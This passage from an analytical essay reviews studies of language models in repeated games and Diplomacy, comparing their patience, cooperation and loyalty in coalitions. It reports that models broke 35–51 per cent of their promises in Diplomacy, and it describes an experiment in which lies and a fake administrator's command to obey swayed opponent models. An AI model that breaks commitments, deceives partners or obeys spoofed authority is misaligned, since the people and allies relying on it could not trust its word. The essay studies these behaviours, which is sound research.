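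Some models may have no stable preference to measure. *Utility Engineering* left models that gave inconsistent answers out of its main analysis, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not fit normal discounting. But in Fish and colleagues' test, the answers were fairly consistent, especially among newer models. To learn how patient a system is, a developer would have to test it in a setting close to the one where it would be used.

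### Task length is not patience

Discussions of AI progress often mention a model's "time horizon", which is easy to confuse with patience because Edelstein uses the same phrase for how heavily a government discounts the future. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the phrase for how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

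A model's time horizon measures its capability on long tasks, where a task's length is the time a person would need. The model may finish much faster than that, and the test never involves giving up a reward now for a larger one later. A system with an annual δ of 0.5 could therefore have a time horizon of a month if it were good enough at long tasks, and an extremely patient one might fail at anything that takes a person more than five minutes.

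METR's figure also differs from the planning horizon defined earlier, although long tasks usually require some planning. A capable AI member might be better at running an embargo or judging whether a leader could keep its promises, but its score on METR's tasks would not show which offers would tempt it.

### Repeated games with an uncertain end

Rounds of a game between language models take seconds, so how a model values next year's money hardly matters. Its effective δ is the chance of another round, as in the experiments with people. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this chance in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0.

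Most of the tournaments began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of two language models and ten simple strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and the more successful kinds gained copies at the expense of the rest. Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the moves so far and the probability that the match would end after that round.

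With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated above and below that threshold.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the expected length of the game as theory predicts. GPT-4o mini did not, and cooperated most in the tournament with the shortest expected games. By the third phase of that tournament it had no copies left, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. Gemini averaged only slightly more points per move than GPT-4o mini (2.21 against 2.17), but the rules for adding copies magnified the difference.

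The models also wrote a short explanation for every move. In a sample from the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini mentioned the length of the match in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o mini in only 3 of 10. In one case GPT-4o mini noted the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, then cooperated to build trust. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning shaped the choices, although a written explanation may not describe what produced a move. They ran each tournament only once, so chance might explain Gemini's drop from 85 to 77 per cent, but it is unlikely to explain the drop from 77 to 2 per cent.

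A coalition member that played like Gemini 2.5 Flash might stay only until it thought the coalition was near its end, so a leader could gain just by making the coalition look doomed. A member that played like GPT-4o mini would be harder to drive out this way, but a partner that cheated could exploit it.

Such conclusions depend on what the models are told in the prompt. In one game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models could exchange messages, and average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through round 15. The paper's first version described the game as having a known maximum length, in which case theory predicts defection from the start. The revised version notes that the models were never told about the limit. If they expected the game to continue, their cooperation was consistent with equilibrium.

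### Repeated games with a known last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, many of them newer, in 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts stated the number of rounds in advance. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4 per cent.

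Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and stayed above 54 per cent until round 9, but never cooperated in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent that Affonso gives as typical of people. He suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for this model, or that it may not have applied backward induction, in which a player expects defection in a known last round and therefore defects in earlier rounds too.

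The last round is the part of these games most like a side deal with a leader that is about to win for good, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. A member that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro would stay loyal until the point where its loyalty decided the outcome. Even Claude Opus 4.6's rate would protect a coalition poorly if it needed every member. If it had three such members deciding independently, all three would hold firm less than a fifth of the time.

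Several models were also unforgiving. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 0.3 per cent of the time after its opponent defected, which is close to grim trigger. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 93 and 4.5 per cent. An earlier paper, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), found the same tendency in GPT-4, which defected for the rest of the game after a single defection by its opponent.

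Unforgiving members would make grim trigger's threat more believable, but a false report that a partner had taken the leader's money could then destroy the coalition. Not every model is unforgiving. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, went back to cooperating 63 per cent of the time after an opponent had exploited it.

Affonso's rankings need some caution. The nine most advanced models completed only one trial in each condition. They also played only against fixed strategies, while the other models played one another as well, so the overall rates come from different sets of opponents. The trials he describes for the two groups add up to about 58,000, but he gives the total as 51,906. Still, differences in opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's result, since it cooperated only 2 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated.

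Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 per cent of rounds in Affonso's study. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's, it cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds when each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. Those matches also lasted about ten rounds on average. The known ending in Affonso's matches may account for much of the gap, but the opponents and prompts differed too.

### Patience and cooperation in the same models

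Seven models appear in both Fish and colleagues' test of time preference and Affonso's games. If patience alone made models cooperative, those with low interest rates should cooperate more. The table shows six of the seven, omitting GPT-4.1 because Affonso does not give its overall cooperation rate in the main text.

| Model | Implied annual interest rate | Cooperation in Affonso's games |
|---|---|---|
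| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 69–72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 39–40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8% | 69–72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.3% | 56% |

The most patient model cooperated least, and the least patient one cooperated in more than half of its rounds. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and there is little theoretical reason to expect one when the rounds are seconds apart. But the table does show that a coalition should not choose its AI members by their answers about money, because a model may choose to wait five years for a larger payment and still defect against a cooperative partner in the next round.

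Cooperation rates and implied interest rates also change from one model version to the next. Cooperation fell from 38.5 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Implied interest rates fell from 11.4 to 6.8 per cent between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but rose from 5.4 to 11.3 per cent between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Developers have already replaced many of these models. A coalition would have to retest its AI members after every update.

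### Whether the models recognise the game

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may repeat textbook advice instead of working out what to do. Researchers try to prevent this by disguising the game. Affonso labelled the options with random pairs of letters. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls them blue and yellow. It also tells the models that they are human decision-makers with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, a role that might change how they play.

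These disguises leave the payoffs visible, and a model that knows the game could recognise it from those four numbers. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and a mixture of opponents make memorised answers much less useful. That is probably true of a memorised sequence of moves, but the argument is less convincing for a general rule such as "defect when the game is likely to end soon", which appears in many textbooks and would produce Gemini 2.5 Flash's results.

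Recognition matters less if a model would apply the same rule outside the laboratory. But in a real side deal, the member would have to estimate c, r, s and q from diplomatic messages and uncertain intelligence instead of reading them from a table of payoffs, and might not notice that a familiar theory applied.

### Promises and alliances in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to that situation. Seven powers compete for territory in Europe before the First World War, and a power usually cannot advance far without help. Players negotiate in private, and their agreements are not binding (*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, 2025). They then reveal their moves at the same time.

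Akata and colleagues found that models did well in games that reward self-interest but had trouble coordinating, and that better prompts could help. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) built on this result to let ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In its main test, one model played France and copies of a small model, Devstral Small, played the other six powers.

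To measure reliability, the study followed four models through eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises that the model playing France made to other powers, and a second copy judged whether France's next moves kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise.

| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support for another power's units |
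|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |

A leader often needs only neutrality from other players, and the models kept promises of neutrality more often than any other kind. A coalition needs its members to act, and the models broke most of their promises to do so. This comparison may exaggerate their disloyalty, because the judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. In the main test, the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. The judges were also not very precise, as three versions of GPT-4o agreed 84 per cent of the time in a check on 50 messages.

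Duffy and colleagues also compared games with and without messages. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a statistically insignificant lead. Average scores were about 41. The researchers suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, but its lead might instead have shrunk because Kimi K2 gained more from messaging. Other powers usually became less friendly towards a player as its army grew, but o3 stayed on good terms with them even when its army was large. A rising power with that skill might face a weaker coalition.

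The comparison removed both public and private messages from these games, so it cannot isolate the effect of secrecy. Two-player tests cannot isolate it either, because there is no third party to hide messages from. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, each model represents a nation and can send the other a short, non-binding message before every round.

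### Attempts to divide a hostile bloc

One experiment by Duffy and colleagues resembles a wedge strategy. They set up a game in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, then gave the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to win some of them over. Mistral Small played the six opponents. The researchers tried six methods of persuasion in 20 games each and counted a success whenever an opponent stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

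Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved very little. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time. A fake administrator's command to obey worked best, succeeding 31 per cent of the time. A leader that could deceive an AI member in this way would not need to pay it, and the member's patience would not protect the coalition. But the experiment targeted only one small model, and it measured what the opponents said about Turkey, not whether they stopped attacking it.

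Turkey was the weak party and offered arguments rather than a reward, so this was still not a side deal from a dominant player. The closest thing to a deal that offers a reward is in *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game for two models in which either player can issue an ultimatum. A player that accepts loses at once but receives 0.5 points, compared with 0 for an ordinary defeat and 1 for a draw. A player that expects either a draw or a defeat should therefore accept if it thinks a draw is less than 50 per cent likely. The rules guarantee the 0.5 points, so q is 1, and there are no allies to abandon.

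A direct test would require only modest changes to these games. Three models could each earn 3 points per round while all of them held firm. A scripted leader could then offer one of them 8 points immediately and promise 5 in every later round. The model would receive the 8 points for certain, but the leader would keep its promise only with a stated probability q and would otherwise pay nothing more. If the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, a model that cared only about its own points and trusted the others to hold firm should refuse when q is below 0.49 and accept when it is higher. With a 30 per cent chance of ending, the threshold should fall to 0.17. A model that switched at the same q in both versions would not be taking the game's expected length into account. If a model refused even when q was 1, it would be staying loyal for some reason other than patience.
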